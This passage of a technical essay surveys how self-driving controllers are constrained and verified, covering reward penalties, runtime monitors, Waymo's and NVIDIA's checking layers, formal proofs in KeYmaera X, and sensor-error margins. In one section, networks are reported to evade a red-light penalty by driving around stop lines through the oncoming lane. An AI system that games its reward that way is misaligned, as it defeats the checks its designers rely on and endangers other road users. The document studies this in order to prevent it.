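At 10 m/s and the maximum weight, *P* is 2. If a crash would also make the car lose eight later waypoints, *F* is 2. The network then scores highest on average by accepting up to a 6% chance of a collision to gain one waypoint. A collision penalty ten times larger would lower this to about 1%, and no finite penalty would lower it to zero. With a very large penalty, the car may score highest by staying parked, because it can never be certain of avoiding a crash.

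With a soft limit, the network learns to exceed 3 m/s² in an emergency, because a full second above the limit lowers the score by at most 0.1 points, far less than a collision does. A hard limit doesn't allow that exception, which is why the car in the earlier example hit the stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. But the network may also exceed a soft limit for convenience, since two seconds of hard cornering lower the score by at most 0.2 points, less than one waypoint is worth.

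A penalty also acts only during training. On the road, no component checks the command against the rule behind the penalty, so the network can break that rule in an unfamiliar scene even if it never did so in the simulator.

### Loopholes and unfamiliar traffic

Sisask and colleagues tested their networks in the CARLA simulator with every weight at its maximum. They then inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the networks. About 84% came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the stop line.

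In the other 16%, the network had learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the stop lines through the oncoming lane. This worked because the simulated lines covered only the lane leading into the junction. A filter that used the same lines would also have allowed the manoeuvre, because the researchers had defined a violation too narrowly. The filter would still have prevented the car from crossing the line itself, whatever the reward.

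Scale may reduce such behaviour. Gigaflow's network ran almost no red lights in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow's rule was very similar to theirs. Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger than the network with the loophole and was trained on 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57. Nobody has shown that these differences explain the result.

The networks from Tartu received no penalty for stop-sign violations, because the researchers' map did not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. In 62% of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the car had no other vehicle to interact with. In 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The networks had learned roughly when to yield, but not to stop at a sign when the road was empty.

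Other researchers have found that networks trained by self-play handle unfamiliar drivers badly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests networks trained with either a simple or a more elaborate set of penalties. Both kinds rarely collided with copies of themselves, but they collided more often with vehicles that followed a standard car-following formula. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied penalties with solving this problem, but adds that engineers must then search for the right mixture.

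In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), networks trained by self-play alone improved quickly as the number of maps grew. In tests among vehicles using the car-following formula, the share with a collision in which the network was at fault fell from 43% with ten maps to 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000 maps, and the two figures' margins of error overlap, so adding maps had stopped helping on this measure. A rate of a few per cent is still far too high for driving on real roads.

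### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, agrees with much of the case for training. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai writes that the company has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, which learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". He disagrees with Tesla about what should happen to the model's output. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that a car, unlike a chatbot, cannot start again after a mistake.

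Waymo places what it calls an independent validation layer in each car. The layer tests every path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Thirumalai calls this design non-negotiable for driverless cars.

He also describes the layer as AI-based, using techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. How thoroughly engineers can verify the layer depends on what the AI does. If learned software only measures the speed and distance of other vehicles, and a short program then checks whether the car could stop, engineers can verify the program and test the measurements separately. If a network judges whether a path is acceptable, its output alone does not guarantee that the path is safe, as Hsu and colleagues warned about filters that use learned safety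 values. Waymo's description is consistent with either design or a mixture of the two.

The layer's independence matters as much as its contents. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the layer separate and rigorous, but also describes one large model that generates the car's paths, predicts what other road users will do and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the checker uses those signals, some errors may affect both the path and the check.

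A small overlap between the driving model's errors and the checker's would remove most of the benefit. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the checker catches 99 out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a million hours. If instead a tenth of the dangerous paths come from mistakes that both share, such as failing to detect a lorry, and the checker misses all of those, a dangerous path gets through once in about 92,000 hours, or about eleven times as often.

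Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This figure reflects the whole car, including its lidar, radar, maps and driving model, so it doesn't measure how much the checker contributes. The company could estimate that by replaying the paths the checker rejected in simulation and counting how many end in a crash.

### Nvidia's two stacks and Mobileye's modules

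For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end model, which does the core driving, with a "parallel classical safety stack". A stack is the full chain of software from sensing to control, and "classical" here means the older design with separate modules. NVIDIA describes this second stack on its product page as a safety-certified stack for perception and planning. If it uses its own software to detect objects, it could detect a lorry that the end-to-end model misses, although a sensor failure would still affect both.

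Outside assessors have examined parts of the system. NVIDIA's safety report lists a certificate from TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, confirming that the operating system meets the strictest level of the car industry's functional-safety standard. TÜV Rheinland, another testing organisation, assessed the driving software against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA received five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA credits the car's active safety features with part of that result.

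These checks support the claim that the components work as designed. They don't measure how often the classical stack corrects a bad decision by the end-to-end model, which is what matters for the comparison with Tesla. The CLA is also a level 2 car, so a driver supervises both stacks.

Mobileye developed RSS, the most developed published rules for such a checker, but there is little evidence about whether its current products use them. An investor forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), quotes the company on a "compound AI system" that combines end-to-end perception with other components. The post infers that Mobileye has kept separate modules and can therefore insert restrictions between them. Those restrictions could include RSS, but an outsider's inference does not establish that RSS limits the cars on sale now.

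### Correcting a whole path with PC-Diffuser

Researchers can measure a checker's contribution more directly than companies have by running the same model with and without it. In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) did this for a diffusion planner, a network that starts with a random path and removes the randomness in steps until a sensible path remains. Such planners usually drive well but can propose a path that leads to a collision in an unusual scene.

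PC-Diffuser corrects the path at every one of those steps. It first uses a simple model of steering and speed to compute how a car would follow the network's current estimate of the final path. Then it applies a barrier function based on the distance between the car's outline and another vehicle's. If the car would approach the other vehicle too quickly, PC-Diffuser lowers the car's speed but leaves the steering unchanged. It then adds some randomness back to the corrected path and returns it to the network, which can adapt the rest of the plan before the next correction.

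Ku and Lyu leave the steering unchanged because a filter that changes it can create a new danger. In one of their scenes, the planner turned left into the path of an oncoming car. A competing filter avoided the collision by swerving into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then completed the turn.

They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that recreates recorded traffic in simulation, and picked the 68 scenes in which the planner alone had crashed. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles, but it is zero if the car causes a collision.

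| Method added to the planner | Scenes with a collision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 |
| Steering the randomness towards safer paths | 74% | 0.15 |
| Look-ahead filter with a barrier function | 79% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser, correcting only the finished path | 17% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser, correcting every step | 10% | 0.59 |

On the full benchmark, the average score rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The 68 scenes make up about 7% of the benchmark, so their improvement from 0 to 0.59 accounts for roughly 0.04 of that rise. On average, the corrections therefore seem to have done little harm in the other scenes. On a separate set of 280 difficult scenes, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

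Correcting every step takes five times as long as running the planner alone and allows only two new plans per second, so a car at 25 m/s travels 12.5 metres between plans. Correcting only the finished path takes 1.5 times as long as the planner alone, so designers might need to accept its higher collision rate to let the car react faster.

PC-Diffuser still crashed in seven of the 68 scenes. Ku and Lyu blame the simulated traffic, which sometimes closes in on the car from all sides. Their proof also has gaps that could matter on a road. In the proof, a safe speed always exists because the car can choose zero, but a car travelling at 10 m/s would have to brake at 100 m/s² to stop in a tenth of a second, about ten times what its tyres can deliver. The formula also leaves out the other vehicle's movement, although an oncoming vehicle could still hit the car after it stops.

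### Crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction

A van has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. To pass it, the car has to enter the oncoming lane. Suppose the car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² to 5 m/s, and travels 30 metres before it is back in its own lane. This takes 7.25 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 101 metres in that time, so the two cars have to be at least 131 metres apart when the first sets off.

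A checker that never allows a car to cross a solid line would leave it stuck behind a broken-down van indefinitely. Elluswamy describes this brittleness. Engineers can add an exception for obstructions, but the checker must then tell a broken-down van from one waiting at a traffic light. Hazard lights, an open bonnet or a driver standing on the pavement would help, but recognising them takes learned software. Each such exception makes the checker more useful but also harder to verify.

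Training alone has trouble with the same distinction. If the penalty is 1 point for crossing the line and 0.05 points for every second of waiting, crossing scores better whenever the expected wait is longer than 20 seconds. Crossing is sensible behind the broken-down van but dangerous behind a queue at a 40-second red light. A network trained on human driving might learn the difference, since people rarely overtake such queues. The networks that Sisask and colleagues trained used the oncoming lane to get round red lights and to pass other vehicles. Passing led to three of one network's 15 collisions with vehicles. In other tests, the car met an oncoming vehicle while passing, both stopped, and neither gave way.

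Both sides could accept treating the two rules differently. A checker can enforce the 131-metre gap without exceptions because the gap follows from physics, while the network learns from a penalty or human examples when crossing the line is reasonable. PC-Diffuser already works roughly this way, with the planner setting the path and the barrier function limiting the car's speed along it. This split would not guarantee that the car never crosses a solid line without good reason. Waymo includes traffic law in its checks, so its layer must either recognise reasonable crossings or make the car wait.

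The van may also block the view. If only 80 metres of the oncoming lane are visible, a strict checker has to allow for a car just out of sight, so it will block the manoeuvre every time. A human driver would edge over the line to see further. The checker could allow this if its designers assumed that an oncoming driver will notice the car and brake. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², that driver would stop in 38 metres.

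## What can be proved about a bounded controller

When engineers call a bounded driving system "verified", they may mean that the envelope prevents collisions in a mathematical model of traffic, that the code in the car enforces the envelope, or that the network stays inside the envelope even without that code. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

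comma.ai's tests of the panda firmware are evidence that the code enforces openpilot's limits, but those limits don't prevent collisions. The RSS proof shows that its distances prevent rear-end crashes in a model, but a programmer could still make a mistake when turning the formula into code. A network with a ConstraintNet layer stays inside its safe set by design, which helps only if someone has shown that the set is safe.

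### Proving that an envelope prevents collisions

A proof about driving has to cover both the controller's commands, which change at separate moments, and the car's motion, which is continuous in between. Differential dynamic logic describes both in one small programming language. A program can set a variable to a particular or arbitrary value, continue only if a condition holds, let variables follow a differential equation for a while, or repeat. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α.

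Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a simplified car at position *p* on a line. The car must stay where *p* is positive, as if there were a wall at zero. At least once every *T* seconds, the controller picks a velocity *v*, which takes effect at once. The envelope allows any *v* for which *p* + *Tv* > 0. In words, the formula to prove is

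*p* > 0 → [(pick *v* with *p* + *Tv* > 0; move at *v* for at most *T* seconds)*] *p* > 0,

where the star means any number of repetitions. If *T* is half a second and the car is 10 metres from the wall, the envelope allows any velocity above −20 m/s.

The proof is by induction. If *p* is positive when a cycle starts, the car's position during the cycle lies between *p* and *p* + *Tv*, which are both positive, so the next cycle also starts with a positive *p*. The proof doesn't depend on the length of the trip, so the result holds for unlimited time. It also holds for every controller that stays within the envelope, including networks not yet trained.

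The main theorem of Prebet and colleagues is about two cars in one lane. The front car may change its acceleration at any moment, within its limits. The rear car's controller runs at least once every *T* seconds, possibly at irregular intervals, and its brakes always deliver at least *b*_r when asked. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed. The theorem applies if the gap between the cars at the start is larger than

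*v*_r²/2*b*_r − *v*_f²/2*b*_f,

where *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *b*_f is the hardest braking either car is capable of. (The cars must also not overlap.) This means that if both cars braked immediately, the front one as hard as possible and the rear one at only *b*_r, the rear car would still stop in time. For the earlier pair of cars at 30 m/s, with *b*_r = 4 m/s² and *b*_f = 8 m/s², this is the 56 metres that reachability analysis also gave. A car that starts closer may be unable to avoid a crash whatever its controller does.

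From a permitted start, the rear car never hits the front one, provided it checks each command and brakes at *b*_r or harder when the check fails. A command to accelerate at *a* needs extra room, because the car may be stuck with that command for a whole cycle. Unless the car would stop within the cycle, the extra distance is

(1 + *a*/*b*_r)(*v*_r*T* + ½*aT*²).

The table gives the gap that each command needs in the same example.

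| Command | Controller runs at least once a second | At least every 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 56 m | 56 m |
| Hold speed | 86 m | 59 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 103 m | 61 m |

The 103 metres is also the RSS distance under these assumptions, because the two formulas are algebraically the same. The RSS distance can be too short if the rear car's assumed braking is stronger than the front car's, as in the earlier example of a car following a lorry. Prebet and colleagues include a condition in their model that excludes this case, because the theorem would be false without it.

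They built the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The car-following proof has about 21,000 steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in 15 seconds. A core of about 2,000 lines checks every step, so errors elsewhere in the program cannot make a false proof pass. A team that included Platzer has formally verified that core, so the remaining doubt is whether the model describes real roads accurately.

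A second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the controlled car is in front and must accelerate to avoid being hit from behind. Each theorem covers only two cars, so neither deals with the conflict that RSS avoids, in which a car would have to brake for one vehicle and accelerate for another.

### Deriving a runtime monitor from the proof

The theorem is about a mathematical description of a controller, but a real car runs code. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, connects the two. It takes the controller's part of the proved model and derives a formula that relates the values before a control step to the values after it. For the car in front of the wall, the formula is

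*p*⁺ = *p* and *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 and *t*⁺ = 0,

where the plus sign marks a new value and *t* is the time since the controller last ran. The controller must leave the position alone, choose a velocity that passes the test and restart the clock. If the values in the running system satisfy the formula, the proved model allows that step, so the theorem covers it. If they don't, the filter uses a fallback. The check needs only a little arithmetic and some comparisons, so it takes almost no computing time.

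ModelPlex derives the formula by proof, which removes the risk that a programmer miscopies it from a paper. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the monitor and its fallback into executable code and proves the code is correct, including the computer's arithmetic.

Prebet and colleagues applied the monitor to a network that drives in a highway simulator. The network scores three actions (brake, hold speed, accelerate) and takes the one with the highest score. They compared two ways of handling an action that fails the monitor's check. The monitor can switch to the braking fallback, or it can select the highest-scoring action that passes. Suppose accelerating has the highest score and holding speed the next highest. In the one-second example above, at a gap of 90 metres, the fallback would brake, while the other method would hold the car's speed.

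Each cell in the next table gives the average simulator score (higher is better) and the share of 1,000 runs that ended in a crash. Every run began in a state from which the theorem guarantees safety.

| Front car | Network alone | Monitor with braking fallback | Best permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's usual driver | 17.6, 0% | 16.7, 0% | 17.6, 0% |
| Makes an emergency stop | 5.4, 99.6% | 16.5, 0% | 16.5, 0% |

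The monitor prevented nearly a thousand crashes, and the more flexible method had no downside in ordinary traffic. However, the researchers ran a Python version of the monitor without VeriPhy's guarantees about the code. The proof therefore covers the rule the program was meant to apply, but the evidence that the program applies it correctly comes from these tests.

ModelPlex can also derive a monitor for the surroundings, which checks whether the vehicles move as the model predicts. Prebet and colleagues planned to restrict the network only while this check succeeded, because the theorem gives little assurance when the model is wrong. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have left the network unrestricted in most situations. They instead checked only that the speeds and the gap still met the theorem's starting condition.

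### A safety net for an off-road vehicle

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, used the same tools for steering the US Army's autonomous MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. A separate planner sets waypoints, each with a location, a heading, a speed limit and an error margin, and a network drives the vehicle from one to the next. A state is "safe" if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint within the margin. The planner is responsible for keeping the waypoints away from obstacles.

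Kopylov and colleagues proved two theorems. The first is that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The second is that every safe state offers at least one safe command until the vehicle arrives, which rules out the problem that the headway barrier had with weak brakes, where no permitted command was left. However, the second theorem guarantees only that the command is safe for some length of time, which could be shorter than a real computer's control cycle. The model avoids this by assuming that the controller can react at any instant.

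The proof took several months. When the researchers described the vehicle by its position and velocity, the formulas became so large that software needed hours just to try simplifying them. They made progress by describing the vehicle by the centres of the tightest left and right circles it could drive. Their first definition of a safe state was also too strict. It ruled out waypoints that the planner kept generating, so they had to relax it and prove the theorems again.

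The network had three hidden layers of 96, 32 and 16 neurons. In a simple simulator, an early version reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, but the real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. The researchers retrained the network on a more detailed simulation, and the Army's evaluators then found that it followed the planned path more closely than the existing controller but sometimes accelerated too aggressively.

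Kopylov and colleagues could not update the safety net in the same way. The proof assumes a vehicle that steers instantly on flat ground, and the net worked in the simple simulator, which is close to that model. They write that the net is not yet applicable to the real vehicle. They think their manual approach is unlikely to succeed for a model with friction, delays and uneven terrain, and they plan to use neural networks to help find parts of the proof.

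### Interval analysis of a small network

A network that could never leave the envelope would not need a monitor. Testing cannot prove that a network will never leave it, because even a small network has infinitely many possible inputs. Verification tools therefore calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The first receives *x* and the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs:

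*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

This is the absolute value of *x*. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, the true range of *y* is [0, 1].

Interval analysis computes the range of each neuron's output and combines the ranges. Both neurons' outputs lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. This range is correct but too wide, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which no *x* can cause. If *y* were an acceleration with a limit of 1.5 m/s², the method would raise a false alarm.

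Splitting the input at zero gives the true range of *y*. For *x* in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 1], so *y* lies in [0, 1]. For *x* in [0, 1], the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs a value in [0, 1], so *y* again lies in [0, 1]. This proves that *y* stays within the limit of 1.5 for every *x* in [−1, 1].

Interval analysis can overestimate the range of a network's outputs but never underestimate it, so if the computed range stays within a limit, the outputs do too. If the computed range exceeds the limit, the violation may not be real, and the tool has to split the inputs further or find an input that causes one. Splitting can also make exact calculation easy. For example, if a network computes |*x*|, splitting its inputs at zero leaves a straight line in each half, −*x* or *x*.

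Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with *N* of them can have up to 2^*N* pieces, one for each combination, or about 10⁸¹ for 270 neurons. Most of these combinations never occur, and good tools skip many of the others, but the worst case still grows exponentially.

### Reducing an unlimited drive to one step

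Knowing a network's output range is not enough to show that a car is safe, because each command changes the next input. One option is to calculate where the car could be after each step, but the errors build up and the calculation can cover only a finite number of steps. VerSAILLE, a method from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), avoids this step-by-step calculation by reusing the proof about the envelope.

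That proof comes with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. In the simple example it is *p* > 0. VerSAILLE requires that, in every state satisfying the invariant, the network's command passes the ModelPlex monitor:

if *p* > 0, then *p* + *T* · *g*(*p*) > 0,

where *g*(*p*) is the network's output. If this holds, the first command passes the monitor, so the invariant also holds at the next step. There the network's command passes again, and so on without end. The verification tool only has to examine a single step, and the differential equations are already dealt with in the proof.

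Suppose *T* is half a second. A network that computes *g*(*p*) = −*p* approaches the wall at 10 m/s from 10 metres away. At every distance, it covers at most half the way to the wall before its next decision, so it meets the condition. A network that computes −3*p* fails because, from 10 metres away, it would approach at 30 m/s and could travel 15 metres before its next decision.

For cars, the condition contains squared speeds because stopping distance depends on the square of speed. Standard tools for verifying networks handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines, pass the simplified problem to a standard tool, and check every violation it finds against the exact curve. This check is manageable within any region of inputs where the network is linear.

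The next table lists the larger networks that they and Prebet et al. checked. A result of "unsafe" means the tool found commands the proof does not cover, and simulations confirmed that some of these commands lead to collisions or near misses.

| Network | Number of ReLUs | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 256 | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 1.5–5 minutes |
| Cruise control, retrained | 256 | Safe except at very small gaps | 1–5 minutes |
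| Aircraft collision avoidance, two networks | 270 each | Safe if the other aircraft flies level | 17–21 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, six networks | 270 each | Unsafe | 3.7–5.5 hours |
| Highway driving, two cars | 512 | Unsafe | 3.6 hours |
| Highway driving, up to five cars | 32 | Unsafe | 1.9 hours |

The retrained cruise-control network is the closest example here of a learned driving controller with its own safety proof. Teuber and colleagues started about 13% of its extra training runs in the regions where the tool had found violations. After two rounds, the only unsafe inputs left were at gaps below 0.08 units, which an emergency brake could handle. VerSAILLE covered all the states and unlimited time in 124 seconds, while the best competing tool took 711 seconds to show that the same network was safe for a tenth of a second in 0.009% of the states.

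The cruise-control model is very unlike real driving, though. The front car drives at constant speed, and the rear car can accelerate and brake at up to 100 units. If those units are m/s², this is about ten times what tyres can deliver. A car with such brakes could stop from motorway speed within a few metres, so the network's choice of command affects safety in few states.

The aircraft networks produce advice for a pilot on avoiding a nearby aircraft, with a separate network for each possible previous piece of advice. One unsafe network produced advice for a climbing pilot to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. A partial search of cases where an aircraft is not flying level also found unsafe advice from the two networks listed as safe.

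### Where the highway model and the simulator disagreed

In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues tried to verify networks from a published case study, which comes with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. They found that the specification and the simulator modelled the car's behaviour differently. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s on "brake".

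The researchers changed the simulator's settings and trained a new network, which completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash. But the verification tool found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network broke the proved rule, even with only two cars on the road. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's usual front driver, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop.

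One reason is that the simulator's other cars follow a formula designed to study congestion and rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn about emergency stops. The network's car also always had full braking power in the simulator, although the specification allows weaker brakes, and runs seem to have started from only a small part of the possible states.

To train a second network, Prebet and colleagues gave front cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step and began 80% of the runs in states that meet the theorem's starting condition. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. It had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking front car, but the tool found 11,059 regions of violations. Simulations started from those regions led to 4,852 crashes with the usual driver and 8,713 with emergency stops.

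These counts don't give a crash rate, because the tool searches for dangerous states however rarely a car would enter them. The 1,000 clean runs suggest a rate below about 0.3%, but only for situations like those in the test. Teuber and colleagues saw the same pattern with a simulated airship. It flew 30,000 time steps without hitting anything, even though its controller could issue potentially unsafe commands in large parts of its input space. Those commands mattered only in rare sequences of gusts.

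The simulator's time step caused some highway crashes that seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases with the usual driver and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed even though it braked fully from a state that the proof covers. The simulator moves the cars in short jumps, and these crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues shortened the jumps. Such jumps can lengthen the stopping distance. For example, if a simulator holds a car's speed constant for each tenth of a second, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 79.4 metres to stop instead of 78.1.

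Prebet and colleagues treat their model as correct and the simulator as faulty because the model follows the written specification. They acknowledge that the simulator is not always at fault. With the off-road vehicle, the proved model was at fault, since it differed most from the real machine.

### Why the proofs do not extend to cameras

All these networks receive a few numbers, such as the gap and the speeds, whereas an end-to-end driving model receives images. To verify it in the same way, engineers would need a condition such as "in every image that shows a stationary lorry 80 metres ahead, the model brakes". They can write a formula for the gap at which a car must brake, but nobody has a formula for which images show a lorry 80 metres away, in any light, weather or colour, so the tool cannot check that condition.

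Network size is another obstacle. In the worst case, the running time of the method used by Teuber and colleagues is exponential in the number of neurons and doubly exponential in the number of inputs. For *I* inputs, it grows like 2 to the power 2^*I*, which is 16 for two inputs, about four billion for five and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. The tool usually runs much faster than this, but a network that takes in one colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 2.8 million inputs.

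Even a few more vehicles make proofs harder. When Prebet and colleagues went from two cars to five, they had to assume that each car further ahead was driving faster than the one behind it. This assumption excludes the start of a traffic jam, where the cars at the front slow down first.

Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that their largest verified networks had 270 ReLUs, while related methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. The first highway network was larger, with 512 neurons, but the tool found violations in it and did not prove it safe. Other tools handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check a narrower property, such as whether small changes to one image can change the output. Their results cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a result for one video frame does not carry over to a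 different scene.

Engineers can still verify a small network that receives distances and speeds from separate perception software, but the proof depends on those measurements being right. This design also brings back the separate perception module that Tesla objects to.

### Checking each planned path while driving

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich checks each path the planner proposes while the car drives, so nothing has to be proved about the network. A program calculates every position that other road users could reach from the current situation if they obey the traffic rules. It accepts a path only if the car can follow its first part and then stop or move to safety without entering those positions. This is the stored-fallback check described earlier, but with a set of possible movements for each road user instead of a single prediction.

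Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. A pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead, 3 metres to the side of the car's path, and could walk at up to 2 m/s. The pedestrian could be in the way after 1.5 seconds, and the car would take 3 seconds to get there, so the program cannot accept the whole path. It can accept the next half second, because the car will then be 25 metres away and still able to stop. The program repeats the check every half second and lets the car continue until it is 15 metres away. Another half second would leave only 10 metres, so the car brakes, unless the pedestrian has moved away or traffic law requires the pedestrian to wait.

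Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, tested the method on critical city scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This is good evidence that the check, not the planner, kept the car safe, so the method should also work with a learned planner of any size. However, the scenarios were selected, so the results do not measure how often the method would fail on the road, and the recorded road users could not react to the car.

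Kopylov and colleagues, who prefer proofs made in advance, list several drawbacks of online methods. The calculations run while the vehicle is moving, which also makes the methods hard to use in training, where a simulator may run millions of steps. The results cover only a limited time. Some methods also leave out worst cases, and Kopylov and colleagues cite one that ignores pedestrians who suddenly turn.

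The time limit matters less if every accepted path ends with the car parked in a safe place. Leaving out worst cases is a more serious problem, but it also affects proofs made in advance, because they too depend on assumptions about what other road users might do. Online methods can handle more complicated equations of motion than those proofs can, and the off-road vehicle's safety net lacked such equations.

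## When sensors, roads or other drivers break the assumptions

A proof that a car with bounded commands cannot crash depends on assumptions about its sensors, its tyres and the drivers around it. If one of these assumptions is false, the proof no longer applies, but the car will not necessarily crash. Borquez and Fisac describe such a filter as imperfect, with a margin that may or may not be large enough. How much protection remains depends on which assumption fails and by how much.

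### Errors in the measured gap

A filter calculates the safe set from measurements, so a measurement error passes directly into the safe set. Take the filter that lets a car approach a stationary vehicle until full braking at *b* would only just stop it. If the sensors overstate the distance by *e* metres, the filter brakes *e* metres too late, and the car hits the vehicle at

√(2*be*),

however fast it was travelling at first. With *b* = 4 m/s², an error of 1 metre means a crash at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h), and an error of 5 metres means one at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

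Small errors in measured speed can do as much damage. If a car travelling at 25 m/s measures its speed as 24 m/s, the filter allows 72 metres for stopping. The car needs 78 metres, so it hits the vehicle at 7 m/s.

A longer headway makes the same error less dangerous. In the earlier cruise-control example, the car had to stay 1.8 seconds behind another travelling at 20 m/s. If the sensors always overstate the gap by 5 metres, the car ends up 31 metres behind instead of 36, which is still a reasonable distance. But the filter intervenes too late as the car closes the gap. At 25 m/s and a true gap of 50 metres, the car should brake at 1.4 m/s², but with a measured gap of 55 metres the filter lets it hold its speed.

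### Widening the envelope by the expected error

If engineers know that the measured gap is wrong by at most *e* metres, the filter can subtract *e* from the measurement and use the shortest possible gap. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduces barrier functions with such a margin and relates a learned perception model's largest error to how densely the training data cover the situation. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined the method with a stored fallback and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

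The cruise-control filter requires −5 − 1.8*u* + 0.5*h* ≥ 0, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and *h* is the gap minus 1.8 seconds of travel. If the sensor may overstate the gap by 5 metres, *h* may also be 5 metres too large, so the filter subtracts 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from the left side. At a measured gap of 55 metres, the car then brakes at 1.4 m/s², as a true gap of 50 metres would require. If the measurement was correct, the car brakes harder than it has to.

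A large margin can also leave the car without a permitted command. If the measured gap is 50 metres and could be off by 20, the filter would require braking at 6.9 m/s², which a car limited to 4 m/s² cannot deliver. Rober, Jia and How (2026) note in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that a working barrier function may have no valid version with this kind of margin, and that finding one gets harder as the error grows.

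Steering adds a difficulty, because sensor error can change which direction seems safe. For example, the sensors may be unable to tell whether a post near the middle of the car's path is slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Some filters add a margin to the measured position and steer accordingly, but Rober and colleagues find that these tend to allow collisions as errors grow. Other filters accept only a command that is safe for every position the post could have. No steering command meets that condition here, since steering left helps if the post is on the right but makes things worse if it is on the left. The car may then slow down or stop when it could easily have gone round the post.

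Rober and colleagues propose a compromise. They split the barrier condition into a part *p*(*x*) that does not depend on the command and a part *q*(*x*)*u* that does. Their filter requires

min *p*(*s*) + *q*(*x̂*)*u* ≥ 0,

where *x̂* is the measured state and the minimum runs over every state *s* that the measurement allows. The filter therefore assumes the worst about how the situation is developing, but trusts the measurement about what steering or braking will do. It can fail only if the command has a less favourable effect in the true state than in the measured one. In the cruise-control example, *q* is −1.8 in every state, so the filter cannot fail while the error stays within its limit. With the post, *q* changes sign from one side to the other. The filter can check each chosen command afterwards, and confirm that it is safe if it satisfies the condition by more than the largest possible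 mismatch.

In simulations of a simple moving point and a quadcopter, this filter prevented collisions, while other error-tolerant filters either allowed them or were too cautious. Rober and colleagues also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the guarantee. A four-legged robot using the learned version crossed a field of obstacles despite drift in its position estimate, which caused collisions when the robot used an ordinary barrier function. Rober and colleagues did not test either version on a car.

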